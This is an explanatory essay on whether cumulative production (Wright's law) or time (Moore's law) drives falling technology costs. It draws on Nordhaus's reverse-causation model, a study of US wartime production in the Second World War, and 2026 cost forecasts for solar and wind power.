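When two rules make the same forecasts, the accuracy of those forecasts can't show which rule explains the fall in cost. Suppose again that cost falls at 0.10 a year while cumulative production grows at 0.30. Learning by doing could produce this record, and Moore's law would then hold only because production happened to grow steadily. The cause could also be general scientific progress, in which case the steady growth in production would make Wright's law appear to hold as well.

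Demand could also be responsible. If each 1% fall in price raises sales by 3%, a price that falls at 0.10 a year for reasons unconnected with production will make output grow at 0.30 a year. The data will then show a learning rate of 21% even if nobody learned anything from making the product. Lafond and colleagues mention this possible reverse causation but leave it out of their model. They regard the correlation between cost and cumulative production as well established, but not the claim that production causes the fall in cost.

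Whether production or time lowers cost matters a great deal to a government considering a subsidy. If production does, a subsidy that doubles cumulative production sooner also brings the 21% saving sooner, but if cost falls with time alone, the subsidy buys more units without making each one cheaper than it would have been.

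## Evidence on whether production or time lowers costs

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Nagy and colleagues use the example of a sudden change in the growth of solar production. If that growth halved for ten years, the price of solar modules would fall to about 55% of its starting level under Wright's law and 30% under Moore's. If growth instead rose by half, to 0.477 a year, the price would fall at a rate of 0.38 × 0.477, or 0.181 a year, under Wright's law and end at 16% of its starting level. Under Moore's law, it would still end at 30%.

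A government subsidy that raised production growth by half for ten years could at best lower prices to 16% of their starting level instead of 30%, and it would have no effect on prices if time alone lowers costs. Ordinary industry records rarely show whether production or time is responsible.

### Why ordinary records cannot separate the causes

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, used a simple model to show how reverse causation, in which falling prices raise production, distorts the measured exponent. Experience and time both lower cost in the model:

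rate of cost decline = h + b·g

Here h is the decline due to time alone, b is the true effect of experience, and g is the growth rate of production. Production meets demand, which grows for two reasons:

g = z + ε·(rate of cost decline)

The term z is the growth in demand that would occur at a constant price, for example because population and incomes rise. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Solving the two equations and dividing the rate of cost decline by g gives the exponent that a researcher would measure by fitting Wright's law:

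measured exponent = (h + b·z) / (z + ε·h)

The measured exponent equals b only when h is zero or ε·b is exactly 1. In a 2011 summary of the argument, Nordhaus sets h at 0.01, z at 0.04 and ε at 1. If experience has no effect, the measured exponent is still 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which corresponds to a learning rate of 13%. If b is 0.25, the measured exponent is 0.4, which gives a learning rate of 24% when the true rate is 16%. At this value of b, the formula overstates learning for any elasticity below 4.

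Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, calls the link between cost and cumulative production one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that direct evidence for organisational learning is lacking. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe a simulation that Thompson ran to test the usual method, which is to regress cost on cumulative production. In the simulation, cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next, while demand responded to price. The regressions still found an effect of experience.

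Experience curves also leave out other causes of progress, such as better machinery and knowledge from other industries. Adding a time trend, as Nordhaus's law does, could account for these causes, but cumulative production usually grows too smoothly for a regression to separate its effect from that of time, a problem called multicollinearity.

Nordhaus used American productivity data for 1948 to 2007 to demonstrate the problem. A fit without a time trend gave an exponent of 0.28. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.15, which would mean that cost falls by 77% with each doubling of output. Nordhaus then estimated exponents for 34 industry groups, and without a time trend only four were in the plausible range of 0 to 0.5. The estimates with and without a time trend were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.009. The effects of production and time are especially hard to separate in such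 broad industry groups, because they had produced for decades and their cumulative output grew very steadily.

### American production in the Second World War

A better test needs products whose output changed for reasons unrelated to price and did not keep growing exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such products in American military production during the Second World War. They released a working paper in 2020 and published the final version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2022.

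Battlefield needs determined most wartime demand. In 1940, officials had 12 criteria for awarding contracts, including price. The March 1942 list had only three, starting with speed of delivery, and left out price. Cost still had some influence, since the government could favour the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and an efficient supplier could hope for more orders. But this influence was small compared with the build-up, in which defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942.

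Output then levelled off and fell, which weakened the correlation between cumulative production and time. The published abstract calls this correlation "weak", but the working paper reports values between 0.59 and 0.86, depending on the dataset. Correlations in earlier studies of chemicals were above 0.90. So the war reduced multicollinearity but did not remove it.

The study's *Online Appendix* (2021) records that Ford built 3,773 M-20 armoured cars between May 1943 and June 1945. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car fell almost continuously. This is evidence against Goddard's law, which predicts rising costs when output falls. It is weaker evidence against Moore's law, under which costs would also have kept falling.

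To separate experience from time, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used many products and three kinds of data:

- **Labour hours per unit:** 152 monthly series, of which 124 are for aircraft, five for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly motor vehicles. The Ford figures come from the company's archive and had never been published.
- **Unit costs:** 523 military products, each with one early and one late cost. Greenwald found these in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives.
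- **Contract prices:** ten monthly price indices for the War Department and its branches, from January 1942 to August 1945.

They estimated this equation:

change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log cumulative production) + shock

It is the random-walk form of Wright's law with an added constant, a, for the exogenous time trend. The working paper gives these estimates:

| Data | Exponent without a time trend | Exponent with a time trend | Monthly decline due to time | Share of the total decline due to time |
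|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 0.253 | 0.217 | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.098 | 0.055 | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.189 | 0.106 | 0.4% | 54% |

Experience accounts for the rest, about two thirds of the decline in labour hours, 40% of the decline in unit costs and 46% of the decline in contract prices. The published abstract describes experience and exogenous progress as important "in roughly similar proportions". Monthly output made little difference once the equation included experience and time.

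Leaving out time raised the exponent in all three datasets, as Nordhaus's model predicts. For unit costs, the learning rate is 6.6% without a time trend and 3.7% with one. A planner who left out the trend would expect doubling production to cut unit costs by almost twice as much.

The even split is approximate. For contract prices, neither experience nor time was statistically significant at the 5% level when the equation included both. For unit costs, a second method based on average growth rates gave an exponent of 0.079 and a time trend of 0.2% a month, and again neither was significant. The labour data give the most precise estimates, but they cover only one part of cost.

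The results also depend on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimated from historical records. For example, they estimated that manufacturers built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so they assumed that earlier experience with each model equaled about 20% of its wartime output. Changing these estimates often increased the share due to time, but raising that share above about 70% required implausible assumptions.

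### Differences between products

The average split between the effects of production and time may not hold for a single product. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer analysed 118 of the labour series separately and found that the exponents varied widely, partly because many of the series were short. Contract prices rose for the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods that American firms had long made in large quantities. The researchers left this branch out of their main estimate. For medical and chemical supplies, adding a time trend reversed the sign of the experience effect.

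Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that a subsidy is likely to work only for products whose costs have fallen with experience. This advice is hard to apply because a single product's peacetime record is usually too smooth to separate the effect of experience from that of time.

### From wartime to peacetime

Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs. Boeing's Seattle plant built 6,981 B-17 bombers, and the design was essentially settled after the first 134. Wright first studied aircraft costs in a similar setting. Solar modules and computer chips have gone through many designs, so wartime learning may be a poor guide to their progress.

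Manufacturers also received much new machinery during the war. In the labour data, the time trend of 2.2% a month is about 23% a year, which is too fast to attribute to general scientific progress alone. Extra machinery reduces the hours needed for each unit even if methods do not improve, and the hours do not include the cost of the machines. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined Calship, a large shipyard whose productivity gains had become a standard example of learning by doing. The gains were closely associated with more capital per worker and with lower quality, measured by the risk that a ship would develop dangerous fractures.

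Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also had no monthly figures for research on individual products, although federal military research grew rapidly. If research lowered costs, the equation's estimates for experience and time probably each include some of its effect. They note that much of this research aimed at better weapons, which could raise the cost of each unit. Contracts may instead have reduced learning, since many firms had little direct incentive to cut costs when the government would later renegotiate their profits.

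Some peacetime evidence supports learning by doing more directly. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, describes a study by Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) of a car plant in its first year after a major redesign. Defects fell quickly at first and then more slowly, in line with Wright's law, although the plant's technology changed little during the year. In one case, workers traced a poor fit between two parts to a moulded component, and a small change to the plastic fixed it. When the plant added a second shift, the new shift matched the first shift's defect rate on its first full day, so the plant had built the improvements into its procedures. The study shows learning by doing in one factory, but it measured defects rather than costs and cannot show how much of an industry's long-run cost decline comes from learning.

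The wartime split can still serve as a rough intermediate case for solar modules. If half the historical price decline came from time and half from experience, halving production growth would reduce the annual decline from 0.121 to 0.091. After ten years, the price would be about 40% of its starting level, compared with 30% under Moore's law and 55% under Wright's.

### Progress without matching production

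Funk and Magee studied technologies that improved before commercial production began in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, published online in 2014 and in print in 2015. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's summary, the study found that this progress was substantial. Cumulative commercial production cannot explain those gains, though laboratories may learn by making prototypes. The finding does not show what lowers costs once factories are running.

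Magee and colleagues (2016) compared technical progress with patents, a rough measure of inventive effort, and reported exponential improvement even where patents did not grow exponentially. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) lists their study among 11 publications that found exponential improvement over long periods. Moore's law predicts steady progress even when effort is uneven. But patents are a poor substitute for production figures, since an industry's output can grow exponentially while its patenting does not.

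Evidence from information technology, however, favors Wright's law. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reported in *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011) that progress there had been faster than exponential over long periods. Moore's law with a constant rate cannot account for this acceleration, but Wright's law can if production growth also speeds up. For example, with an exponent of 0.5, if the annual growth rate of cumulative production rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the annual rate of cost decline rises from 0.15 to 0.20. Nagy and colleagues therefore thought in 2013 that Wright's law might perform better over long periods. But growing research budgets could cause the same acceleration, so it is stronger evidence against a constant time trend than for an effect of production.

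### The question in 2026

The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law is still open, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer's *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (November 2026). They forecast the average cost of solar and wind electricity over a plant's lifetime, in 2020 dollars. They split the investment cost of a solar plant into modules and everything else, including installation and permits. Both parts have fallen by about 12% a year.

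If these trends continue, as Moore's law implies, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law, the cost depends on how much solar capacity the world builds, and plausible scenarios for cutting carbon emissions give $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts and use Moore's law in their main results for simplicity.

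The forecasts differ because deployment cannot keep growing at its present rate. If it did, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Growth must slow before then, which would give solar the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, rising rapidly and then flattening as the market fills.

For wind, the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law makes little difference. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other investment costs have shown no overall decline in almost three decades, even as wind capacity grew roughly exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are harder to install, which would have offset any savings from learning. They forecast that wind power will cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, with an eventual floor of about $35.

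Forecasters using Wright's law must also decide whose production counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, examine this for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main types, alkaline and proton exchange membrane, use different materials and manufacturing processes. If a forecaster assumes that they share one learning curve, membrane units get cheaper in the forecast even when only alkaline units are built. Using separate curves for each type, or for Chinese and Western manufacturers, leads to widely different cost forecasts. Atouife and Jenkins also note that nuclear reactors have become more expensive globally as countries have built more of them, although South Korea lowered its costs.

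The coming slowdown in solar growth could provide new evidence. If growth slows because the market is full, the change in demand will be largely independent of price, as it was during the Second World War. If prices still fell by 12% a year, that would be strong evidence against Wright's law. A slower decline would be harder to interpret, because companies with slower sales growth may also spend less on research.
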